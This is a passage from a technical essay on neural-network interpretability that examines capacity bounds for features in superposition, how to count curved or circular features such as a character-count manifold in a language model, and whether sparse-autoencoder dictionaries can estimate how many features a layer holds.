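This falls as the layer gets wider. The two losses are equal at d = ½ k ln(n/k), which is about 130 for the paper's main experiment. The formula for interference holds only for widths well above the transition, so the factor of ½ is rough, but the experiments confirm that the critical width grows as k log(n/k).

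This is the same scaling as for sparse optimisation, although the network has only one ReLU step. One step is enough because the error is averaged over inputs, which allows occasional mistakes that a guarantee for every input would rule out.

Uneven firing rates raise the critical width. When Guo and colleagues made the rates follow a power law, the network represented the most frequent features first and the rarest ones only in wider layers. The total error fell because frequent features got more of the space. Language probably has very uneven firing rates, so a formula based on a single rate may overstate how many rare features a layer represents.

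### The Pythia-410M calculation

Sarkar and Deka use a capacity formula to explain knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They propose that a narrow student loses some of the teacher's features and can't recover them with more training. If each feature is inactive on a fraction α of inputs, their formula allows a layer of width d at most d × g(α) features, where

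g(α) = 1 / [(1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α))]

With equal firing rates, 1 − α is k/n. The critical width, at which n features just fit, is n/g(α), and this simplifies to

d* = k ln(n/k)

This is the sparse-optimisation formula with C set to 1. The Pythia figures give 218.3 × ln(28,665/218.3), or about 1,065, slightly more than the model's width of 1,024.

Sarkar and Deka take this as a sign that the teacher itself is in superposition. But if the formula were a strict limit, the teacher could not hold the features they counted in it. Either some latents are not features, the L0 is wrong, or the true constant is below 1. Holding 28,665 features in 1,024 dimensions would be superposition regardless of the critical width.

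Solving the formula for n shows how much depends on L0.

| L0 | Maximum n at width 1,024 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39 billion |
| 109 (half the reported value) | 1.3 million |
| 200 | 33,500 |
| 218.3 (reported) | 23,800 |
| 250 | 15,000 |

All 28,665 features would fit if L0 were lowered from 218 to 200. L0 depends on the autoencoder's sparsity penalty, so the formula can't give a reliable maximum without independent evidence for the right L0. Sarkar and Deka give a maximum of 27,568 at this width instead of 23,800 because they hold the firing rate constant, so L0 falls to about 210 as the number of features decreases.

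The number of features is no more certain. Sarkar and Deka chose to give the autoencoder 32,768 latents, and 87% of them were alive. A larger dictionary might well have produced a larger count, which is a problem for any estimate based on alive latents. The critical width would change much less, because n appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling the count at the same L0 would raise the critical width by about 150.

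There are also inconsistencies in the paper:

- **L0 at layer 8.** The text gives about 7,400, but the table of results gives 234.9. The table's value leads to a critical width of 1,147, whereas 7,400 would lead to about 10,600.
- **Accuracy on toy models.** The abstract claims a median accuracy above 93%. The results instead give 93.9% as the mean absolute percentage error, which would mean that predictions were typically off by almost as much as the quantity they were predicting. The correlation of 0.93 between predictions and results shows that the formula ranked cases well, not that its values were accurate.
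- **Dense features.** Sarkar and Deka state that g is 1 when every feature is always active. Their formula actually goes to infinity there and gives a critical width of zero. This doesn't affect the Pythia calculation, where features are sparse, but the formula can't hold in general.

The distillation experiment offers only indirect support. Sarkar and Deka trained five students with widths from 128 to 1,024, and the wider students imitated the teacher better. A straight-line fit between the predicted and observed losses explained 99.3% of the variation, but the line had two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only five points. The students also ranged from 18 million to 405 million parameters, so width was not the only difference. The formula implies that the student with a width of 128 has lost 88% of the features, yet classifiers could still detect all six broad concepts tested, such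 as French or legal text, about as well as in the teacher. Sarkar and Deka suggest that the lost features are fine-grained ones, but they didn't test individual features.

### Storing features and computing them

All these limits concern how many features a layer can store, but the network also has to compute those features. Even if a linear readout exists for each of a million stored features, a next layer of 1,024 neurons can't have a separate neuron for each.

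Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on computation by counting parameters. One of their tasks is to take m features and output them in a different order. There are m! possible orders, so a network that can implement any of them by changing its parameters needs at least log₂(m!) bits of parameters, which is of order m log m. A square weight matrix for d neurons has d² entries. If each entry has a fixed number of bits, the number of features the network can compute is at most of order

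d² / log d

The same limit applies to computing many pairwise ANDs, each of which is active when two particular input features are both active. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit. Storing features can take far fewer neurons, as few as order log m when only a fixed number are active at once.

For a single 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with 8 bits per entry, the counting argument gives a maximum of about 480,000 features for the reordering task. The calculation doesn't use L0. The lower bound on parameters already holds with only two active input features, so measuring activity can't tighten it.

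The limit applies to a network that must be able to carry out every task in a large family. A trained model has to carry out only one, and it may need far fewer bits if its computation has a regular pattern. A layer can also receive features that earlier layers computed, so counting the parameters in a single matrix may be wrong. If Pythia-410M could use all of its roughly 405 million parameters, at 16 bits each, to reorder features, the same argument would allow about 245 million features.

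## How should features that form curves or surfaces be counted?

In the bounds so far, each feature has one direction and one strength. An angle doesn't fit this description. Since 359 degrees is next to 0 degrees, a network that keeps similar angles close together has to represent them along a closed curve. We could count that curve as one feature, as one feature for each linear dimension it occupies, or as one feature for each section that a neuron or latent responds to.

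### A population tuned to an angle

Suppose that N neurons respond to an angle θ, such as the direction of an animal's head. Neuron j responds most strongly at its preferred angle aⱼ, and its response falls off on both sides as a Gaussian:

hⱼ(θ) = exp(−(θ − aⱼ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ is the tuning width in radians, and the preferred angles are evenly spaced around the circle. One variable determines all N responses, so the activity traces out a closed curve with local dimension 1.

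To find the linear dimension, write the tuning curve as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2, … cycles around the circle. If the Gaussian is not too wide, the wave with p cycles has an amplitude proportional to exp(−σ²p²/2). Each wave splits into two parts:

cos(p(θ − aⱼ)) = cos(pθ) cos(paⱼ) + sin(pθ) sin(paⱼ)

The factors that contain aⱼ are fixed patterns across the neurons, and the factors that contain θ say how strongly each pattern is present. Every frequency p above zero therefore adds two linear dimensions. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so they are also the principal axes. The power along each axis is the square of the amplitude, and relative to the power at frequency zero it is

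exp(−σ²p²)

De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, derive the same result from the covariance matrix. (Their exponent has an extra factor of 4π² because they measure σ as a fraction of the circle.)

An axis has at least 1% of the zero-frequency power if its frequency p is at most √(ln 100)/σ, or about 2.146/σ. With σ = 0.5 (about 29 degrees), frequencies 1 to 4 meet this threshold, which gives 8 dimensions. With σ = 0.1 (about 6 degrees), frequencies 1 to 21 meet it, which gives 42. Once there are enough neurons to carry these patterns, adding more, such as going from a thousand to a million, changes neither the local dimension nor this count.

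The number of dimensions depends on the cutoff, though. Every wave in a Gaussian has a nonzero amplitude, so without a cutoff the N neurons would span N dimensions, or N − 1 after subtracting the mean. Other common criteria give fewer dimensions than the 1% rule.

| Tuning width | Axes above the 1% cutoff | Axes for 95% of the power, mean included | Participation ratio, mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
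| 0.5 radians | 8 | 6 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 radians | 42 | 28 | 24.3 |

Sharper tuning always requires more linear dimensions, because a narrow bump contains high frequencies. De and Chaudhuri show that this holds for any code of this kind in which each neuron responds to only a small part of the range, not just for Gaussian tuning. They expect the gap between the two dimensions to be modest for head-direction cells, which have broad tuning. It should be much larger for some place cells, which fire when a rodent is in a particular spot and can cover less than 1% of a large environment.

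The gap between local and global dimensionality grows exponentially with the number of variables that a population encodes jointly. If each neuron prefers a particular pair of angles, the power at frequencies p and q is exp(−σ²(p² + q²)), and with a tuning width σ of 0.5 radians, 60 axes pass the 1% cutoff. Two separate populations that each encode one angle would need only 16 axes in total. De and Chaudhuri find that when a population with broad tuning encodes eight variables, capturing 95% of the variance takes more than 600,000 dimensions.

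### Grid cells on a torus

The grid-cell recording Perich uses as his example comes from *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022). A grid cell fires at many places in a room, arranged in a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same module share the pattern's spacing and orientation but differ in where it is centred. Gardner and colleagues recorded six modules in three rats. Their main example has 149 cells, excluding cells that also responded to head direction.

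They reduced each module's activity to six principal components and then examined its shape with persistent cohomology. This method places a ball around every data point, expands all the balls together and records which holes last longest. A torus has one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this pattern as the rats explored an open arena, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The two loops give two circular coordinates, and in five of the six modules these coordinates predicted a cell's firing better than the rat's actual position did.

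Gardner and colleagues chose to keep six components because the rat's position explained much less of the later ones and the torus was clearest with about six. There is also a theoretical reason to expect six. *Hexagons all the way down* (2025) models an idealised grid cell as the sum of three plane waves. As with the tuned ring, each wave needs one cosine pattern and one sine pattern, for six in total. The phases of any two waves determine the phase of the third, so only two phases can vary independently.

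The torus seems to be a property of the cells more than of the task. Gardner and colleagues also found it in most modules during sleep. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* (2024) reports a two-dimensional torus in mice that could only run forwards on a wheel, and a three-dimensional one for cells that also respond to head direction. However, *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) finds that rhythmic activity plays a key role in making the torus appear, so the shape may not come from position coding alone.

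### Days, months and character counts in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported circular features for the days of the week and the months of the year. Since there are only seven days, a flat circle of them has the same local and global dimensions as the three rays in a plane.

Seven unrelated features could have the same dimensions, so the evidence for a single cyclic variable has to come from the order of the points. If we ignore rotations and reflections, the seven days of the week can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders, and only one of these is the calendar order. The twelve months can be arranged in about 20 million orders.

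*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a variable with many more values, the number of characters so far in the current line of text. A language model has to estimate this number to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, although its input is tokens without character counts. Gurnee and colleagues wrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

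When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. Yet a linear probe after layer 1 could predict the count with an R² of 0.985. A linear probe can be this accurate if the curve advances steadily in some direction, even if it bends in others, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the count is an ordinary feature with a single direction.

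Averaging removes most of what the activations contain besides the count, so six is the number of dimensions of this curve, not of the layer's activity as a whole. To test whether the model uses these six dimensions, Gurnee and colleagues took a sentence that ends 42 characters into a line and replaced the average activation for that count with the average for another count. Making this replacement only within the six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break. Deleting the six dimensions substantially harmed Haiku's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

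Gurnee and colleagues regard the six-dimensional curve as a compromise between using one dimension and using 150. Placing 150 evenly spaced values along a single direction would need either a huge range of activation sizes or very small gaps between neighbouring counts. Using 150 perpendicular directions would take up a large part of the layer for one variable. Their idealised version of the curve works like the tuned ring. They start with points on a circle, make each one similar only to its neighbours and keep just the strongest Fourier components. The similarity between two points then falls with distance, becomes negative and rises again, and the character counts in Haiku show the same ripples. Fourier components fitted to the real curve explained at most 10% less variance than the same number of principal components.

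The extra dimensions also allow a computation that a single direction would not. To detect the end of a line, some of Haiku's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) compare the current count with the line width, which has a similar curve. Matching points on the two curves have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before a head's weights act on them. Afterwards, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width, so the head has in effect slid one curve along the other. A linear map can do this on a tuned ring by rotating each cosine and sine pair, but on a single direction it can only stretch or shift.

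The number of characters left on the line is also a single variable, but it covers a smaller range. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in its representation.

Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the curve through sparse features. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these respond to the character count, each over its own range, much as each place cell responds to one part of a track. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count rises. Two or three neighbouring features are active at any one count, and together the ten reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks where it passes each feature's direction.

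### How many latents can one curve take up?

If ten latents can tile a curve, a larger dictionary might tile it with a thousand. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* investigates whether the extra latents would keep reducing an autoencoder's loss, starting with points on a circle of radius 1. With an L1 penalty, the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of latents on the circle.

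The penalty explains why. Exactly reconstructing a point halfway between two latents' directions takes both latents, and their strengths add up to more than 1. The total is 1.41 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.08 with eight, and 1.01 with 24. Finer tiles therefore reduce the penalty, but each further reduction is smaller.

These small gains can matter if the curve is very common, because they compete with the gains from finding rare features. Suppose that the i-th most common feature has a firing rate proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving m latents to a feature reduces its loss to m^(−β). The best allocation makes one more latent equally valuable everywhere, which gives feature i a number of latents proportional to

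i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size. If β is less than α, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes, and the number of features found grows only in proportion to dictionary size raised to the power (1+β)/(1+α). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold with a low β and the others were discrete. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents were all used for the manifold.

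Nobody knows the true values of α and β for language models. Firing rates in Gemma Scope suggest an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but only if each latent corresponds to one feature, which is the point in dispute. For hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, the measured β was about 0.05, low enough to cause the problem.

The best argument against this worry is that real features vary in strength. When the radius of the toy points ranged from 0.5 to 2 instead of staying at 1, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per linear dimension, one for each end of each axis. A likely reason is that each latent has a fixed threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 activates for points within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and for no points at radius 0.5, so it can't act as a narrow tile at every strength. The circular features that Engels and colleagues found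 vary in strength.

Extreme tiling also seems to be rare in trained dictionaries, at least in language models. Finely spaced tiles should have nearly parallel directions, but few latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b had a neighbour that close. Some of the dictionaries examined had only 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one dictionary examined more closely, all of those neighbours were dead. A vision model had many more near-parallel latents, but these could be duplicates.

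Gurnee and colleagues compared three dictionaries of different sizes and found that all three tiled the character count similarly. They call the tiling canonical and suggest that the start of the line anchors it naturally. The number of tiles varied somewhat because some latents split. Three of these covered roughly the same range of counts but responded differently to the width of the line. It is probably a coincidence that ten is close to 12, the number that two latents per dimension would give for a six-dimensional curve, because each of the ten latents covers one stretch of the curve instead of one end of an axis.

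### Three counts for the same curve

We now have three possible counts for each example. For the brain recordings, I treat each neuron as a tile.

| Example | Variables | Linear dimensions | Tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ring, width 0.5 radians | 1 | 8 | N neurons |
| Tuned ring, width 0.1 radians | 1 | 42 | N neurons |
| Grid-cell module | 2 | About 6 | 149 neurons |
| Character count in Haiku | 1 | 6 | 10 latents |
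| Toy circle of radius 1 | 1 | 2 | 4, 8 or 24 latents, as the researcher chooses |

Counting one feature per variable gives an answer that doesn't depend on how sharp the tuning is, how many neurons there are or which autoencoder is used. It also makes computations easier to describe. Sliding one curve along another is a simple operation, but describing it with tiles takes a long list of interactions between pairs of latents. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax".

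But someone has to identify the variable, which can be difficult. Gurnee and colleagues first tried using probes and made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from the sparse features. It can also be unclear what counts as one variable, since most people would call a rat's location a single property even though it takes two coordinates.

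The number of linear dimensions is more useful if we want to know what the next layer can read or how much room a feature takes up. Suppose a neuron in the next layer should respond most at 0 and 180 degrees and least at 90 and 270. This requires cos 2θ, which no linear readout can extract from a flat circle. A linear readout can extract it from a ring with eight linear dimensions, along with every other combination of the first four frequencies.

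But this count depends on the cutoff, so the same ring can have a count of 8, 6 or 4.3. The individual axes also have no special status, like the directions within a region of a mixture of factor analyzers. If strengths must be nonnegative, as in the basic model, each axis needs two features, and the count of 8 becomes 16.

Counting tiles is closest to what researchers do when they report latents as features. An autoencoder finds the tiles without being given the variable, and people can describe each one, for example as "35 to 55 characters into the line". The case for this count is strongest for Haiku, where dictionaries of different sizes give consistent counts. It is weak for the toy circle, where the number of tiles depends more on the dictionary than on the data.

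### Which bounds survive?

The earlier lower bounds on n depend on which of these we count.

| Bound | One per variable | One per linear dimension | One per tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ local dimension | Holds if strength counts as a variable | Holds | Holds if the tiles rebuild the data |
| n ≥ global linear dimension | Fails | Holds | Holds if the tiles rebuild the data |
| n ≥ participation ratio | Fails | Holds | Holds if the tiles rebuild the data |
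| n ≥ L0 of the autoencoder | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

In the first row, strength has to be included among the variables, since a circle whose strength varies fills a disc, which is two-dimensional.

The second row matters most, because the global linear dimension gave the best lower bound for language models. The bound still holds if we count linear dimensions, because features with d₁, d₂, … dimensions cannot together span more than d₁ + d₂ + … dimensions. The count must again include every dimension, even those below any cutoff. The bound also holds if we count tiles, because the rebuilt activations lie in the span of the tiles' directions, apart from a constant offset.

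Linear dimension can greatly overstate the number of variables. Ninety-eight angles with a tuning width of 0.1 radians, each in its own subspace, would fill a layer of width 4,096. A full-rank covariance matrix could therefore reflect thousands of separate properties or fewer than a hundred. The same ambiguity applies to the recordings of a million neurons in mouse cortex. On De and Chaudhuri's figures, the linear dimension of a population tuned jointly to eight variables could keep growing until the recording included more than 600,000 neurons.

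L0 is not a lower bound on the number of variables, because several tiles can be active for one variable. If every feature in Gemma were a curve like the character count, 200 active latents would represent only 70 to 100 variables. L0 can also exceed the number of linear dimensions, since three overlapping tiles could be active at the same point on a flat circle, which spans only two dimensions.

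The capacity results that guarantee a certain width is sufficient still apply if we count linear dimensions and let k be the number of active ones, because they cover every combination of active directions, including directions that always occur together. The results that a certain width is necessary may not apply, because they assume that any k features can be active together, whereas only neighbouring tiles are active at the same time. For 24 tiles, the formula k ln(n/k) would require a width of about 3.2 even if only one tile were active at a time, but a flat circle holds them all in two dimensions.

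## Can the number of features be estimated from a dataset?

Dimensions and interference are consistent with a number of features, n, anywhere from about the width of the layer to many millions. A large sample of text also shows how often things occur, which could narrow the range. If we knew how many features are active on an average token and how often a typical feature is active, we might be able to estimate n by dividing the first by the second.

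### Firing rates and L0

On any one input, L0 is a sum of n terms, one for each feature, where a term is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if feature i has firing rate pᵢ,

average L0 = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds whether or not the features fire independently. If all the features have the same firing rate p, the sum is np, so n is L0 divided by p. With an L0 of 200, a firing rate of one token in 1,000 would mean 200,000 features, and one in 100,000 would mean 20 million.

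Suppose instead that the first feature fires on every input, the second on half, and the i-th on a fraction 1/i. With n features, L0 is the sum of these rates, about ln n + 0.577. A million features give an L0 of 14.4, and a billion give 21.3. This thousandfold difference in n changes L0 by only 6.9, and the L0 of autoencoders trained on the same activations can differ by more than that. If the rates fall a little faster, as i^(−1.5), a million features give an L0 of 2.610 and infinitely many give 2.612.

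The identity does limit the number of common features. If M features each fire at a rate of at least p, they contribute at least Mp to L0, so M is at most L0/p. With an L0 of 200, no more than 2,000 features can fire on at least a tenth of tokens. For rare features, the limit is too loose to be much use. The autoencoder for Pythia-410M had an L0 of 218, which limits the number of latents that fire on more than one token in 100,000 to almost 22 million, but it had only 28,665 of them.

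### How uneven are real firing rates?

Nobody can observe how often a language model's true features fire, but autoencoder latents provide strong evidence against equal rates. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 0.6% of latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens contribute at least ten to the average L0.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time, so the mean firing rate is 64/16,384, or 0.39%. Latents that reappeared in nearly every training run fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, and latents that reappeared in almost none fired on 0.18%. These averages differ by a factor of only 2.4, but they don't show how much rates vary within each group.

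*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic data with 3,200 features and an average L0 of 20. The features' firing rates range from about one input in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale to imitate the long tail in Gemma Scope. The median rate is about one input in 2,240, and dividing 20 by it gives about 45,000 features, which is 14 times too many. Dividing by the mean rate would give exactly 3,200, but the mean rate is by definition L0 divided by the number of features, so one needs that number to calculate it.

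The long-tail case therefore seems much closer to the truth than the equal-rates case. It is harder to establish how fast the tail falls. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens occurs about five times in a training set of 500 million tokens, and an autoencoder is unlikely to learn a latent for it. The rarest features are then missing from the measured distribution, although they could make up most of the n features.

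### Counting alive latents

The most direct way to estimate the number of features is to train a large dictionary and count the latents that are alive. This would work if unneeded latents died, because the count would then stop growing once the dictionary was wide enough.

Korznikov and colleagues give good reason to doubt that counting alive latents can estimate the number of features. They trained ordinary autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, alongside versions whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. They called a latent dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million. By this standard, 0.1% of latents were dead in the ordinary autoencoders and 0.5% in those with random directions. A dictionary of this size would therefore have about 73,650 alive latents with trained directions and about 73,360 with random ones. Both counts are close to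 the number of latents the researchers started with.

### What happens as the dictionary grows

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes eight autoencoders of different sizes trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small (width 768). Five are shown here, with the mean firing rate calculated as L0 divided by the number of latents.

| Latents | Average L0 | Mean squared error | Mean firing rate |
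|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 1.4% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.09% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.04% |

L0 hardly changes from 3,072 latents upwards, so the mean firing rate falls in inverse proportion to the size of the dictionary. Dividing L0 by the mean firing rate would just return the number of latents.

The error might be more informative. If a layer had n equally common features and autoencoders could learn them all, the error should fall as the dictionary grew and then level off at n latents. In GPT-2, the first doubling, from 768 to 1,536 latents, cut the error by 18%, and the last, from 49,152 to 98,304, cut it by 6%, so the gains shrank but did not stop. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) had already reported a similar pattern in larger models, up to GPT-4,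 where the error followed smooth scaling laws in dictionary size and L0. A long tail of features, each rarer than the one before, should produce a smooth curve, but continued splitting of the same features could also produce one.

To separate these explanations, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the error falls, the new latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the latent repeats information already there. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity as a shortcut. Latents whose cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and they called these novel.

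Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and the smallest dictionary has no similar latent. The other 879 mostly covered what the smallest dictionary's 768 latents already covered. So both explanations are partly right. Each of the next three doublings, up to 12,288 latents, also added novel latents, so none of the smaller dictionaries was complete.

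Latents that are not novel can still increase the count. One latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. A curve, such as the one that represents the character count, can also take up several latents. Sparsity also encourages a dictionary to merge features that occur together. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, using two at a time, or with nine, using one for each coloured shape. Switching from six latents to nine lowers L0 from 2 to 1 and raises the count, although the data haven't changed.

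To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rebuilt each one from about four of its own 2,304 directions. For example, it rebuilt the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

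This shows that many latents in a wide dictionary are not the smallest units. That doesn't mean the layer has 2,304 features, because the researchers chose that number too, and the components explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise choosing the size to suit the task.

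### What happens with a different seed

Even at a fixed size, two training runs give different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for their initial weights. They paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. Two latents counted as a match if both methods paired them with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

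On Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 latents had a match, compared with only 30% of the 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. The share fell as dictionaries grew, and it was higher for autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty than for TopK autoencoders. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so one can't dismiss them all as noise.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. If each run drew its 32,768 latents at random from a fixed pool of features, a 42% overlap between runs would imply a pool of 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features.

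Under the same assumption, a latent from one of nine runs should be missing from all eight others with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found that about 35% of latents were missing from all the others. The nine dictionaries therefore contained about 103,000 latents with no match in any other dictionary, which is more than the estimated size of the whole pool. The share of unmatched latents also seemed to level off above zero as they added runs. If it does, every further run adds thousands of new latents, and the pool has no limit.

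The random-draw model fails because some latents are much easier to find than others. In the 96 runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, many latents reappeared in almost every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. The average chance of reappearing was about 0.75, higher than on Pythia, but these runs used a different model and a looser criterion that compared only decoder directions. Hard-to-find latents make the estimate too low, as hard-to-catch fish do in ecology, but latents that appear only once can raise it, because they may not be separate features.

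Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. In each run, the unstable latents were concentrated in a subspace with about 60% of the layer's dimensions, while the stable ones spread over about 80%. The unstable subspace from one run approximated that from another well, even though the individual latents differed. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance, so some of this agreement is expected by chance. Similarly, in synthetic data whose true features lay in a subspace with few dimensions, different runs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

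If this is right, adding up the latents from many runs counts the same region repeatedly. Counting only the stable latents avoids this repetition, and the latents it omits contribute little to the autoencoder's performance. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable latents' lower firing rates, and removing the unstable ones still harmed activation reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. But a count of stable latents cannot exceed the size of the dictionary, and it leaves out any features in the unstable region.

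### Can one pick out the real latents?

An alive latent may not be a feature, so perhaps one could count only the latents that pass a further test. Researchers often ask a language model to describe what a latent responds to, then test whether the description predicts when the latent fires. Korznikov and colleagues applied this and other standard tests to autoencoders whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 after normal training. In a test that uses latents to edit facts, such as the country a city is in, the constrained autoencoders scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

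Those directions were only partly random, because a unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in a direction learned during training. Completely fixed random directions are a stricter control and did worse on some tests. They explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder and 79% for the constrained one. On editing facts, they scored 0.57 to 0.62. But when Korznikov and colleagues picked the best latent for detecting a concept, completely random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as trained ones. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. So autoencoders do learn something from training, but a latent with a convincing description may still not be a feature of the network.

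*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a statistical test that controls for chance matches. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents at one layer of Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. For every latent, he generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates the latent's correlations with the other latents but has no link of its own to the labels. He trained a classifier on the latents and knockoffs together. A latent passed if its classifier weight exceeded its knockoff's by a margin chosen so that, on average, at most 10% of the passes should be false.

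Of the 512 latents, 129 passed. The test measures only whether a latent helps to predict the sentiment of a film review, so it can't show that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them. A latent that reliably detects Python code or the start of a sentence would fail even if it were a real feature. A latent that duplicates another could also fail, because the classifier needs only one of them. The 10% guarantee is also uncertain, because the method treats the latents' joint distribution as Gaussian, although many latents are often exactly zero. The result therefore doesn't justify concluding that a quarter of the dictionary, or about 8,200 latents, are features of Pythia-70M.

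### An effective number of features

Another approach is to give common latents more weight than rare ones, which avoids having to decide which latents are alive. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* takes each latent's total activation over a dataset and divides it by the total for all latents. If sᵢ is the resulting share of latent i, the effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σᵢ sᵢ ln sᵢ)

The negative of the sum is the Shannon entropy of the shares. If only m latents have nonzero shares, F is m when those shares are equal and less than m when they aren't. Ecologists use the same formula to calculate the effective number of species in a habitat. The participation ratio is similar, but it uses squared shares instead of the entropy, and eigenvalues instead of latents.

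The two long-tailed examples show how F compares with n when the autoencoder has found all the features perfectly and every feature has the same strength whenever it is active. Each feature's share is then proportional to its firing rate.

| Firing rate of feature i | Number of features | Average L0 | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/i | 1 million | 14.4 | 11,000 |
| 1/i | 1 billion | 21.3 | 507,000 |
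| i^(−1.5) | 1 million | 2.610 | 24.6 |
| i^(−1.5) | No limit | 2.612 | 25.0 |

In the first two rows, F distinguishes a million features from a billion much better than L0 does, though F is far below n in both rows. In the last two rows, F is about 25 whether there are a million features or infinitely many. An effective number in the thousands is therefore compatible with almost any larger n, depending on the tail.

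Splitting can instead raise F. If a latent with share s splits into m equal parts, F is multiplied by m^s, and if every latent splits in two, F doubles. The paper tests how much this matters on networks with 64 neurons that learned a simple arithmetic task, using dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every size tested, and with a penalty of 10 it collapsed. The plateau is encouraging, but it depends on the penalty, and nobody knows which penalty would be right for a language model.

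The paper's main validation uses 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. The effective number calculated from autoencoder latents correlated at 0.94 with reference values. This is only limited evidence that the method can count features, because the reference values come from applying the same kind of entropy measure to the toy networks' weights and are not independent counts. All 100 networks also received 20 features and differed only in how well they represented them. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so an estimate that was always half the reference value would still have a correlation of 1.

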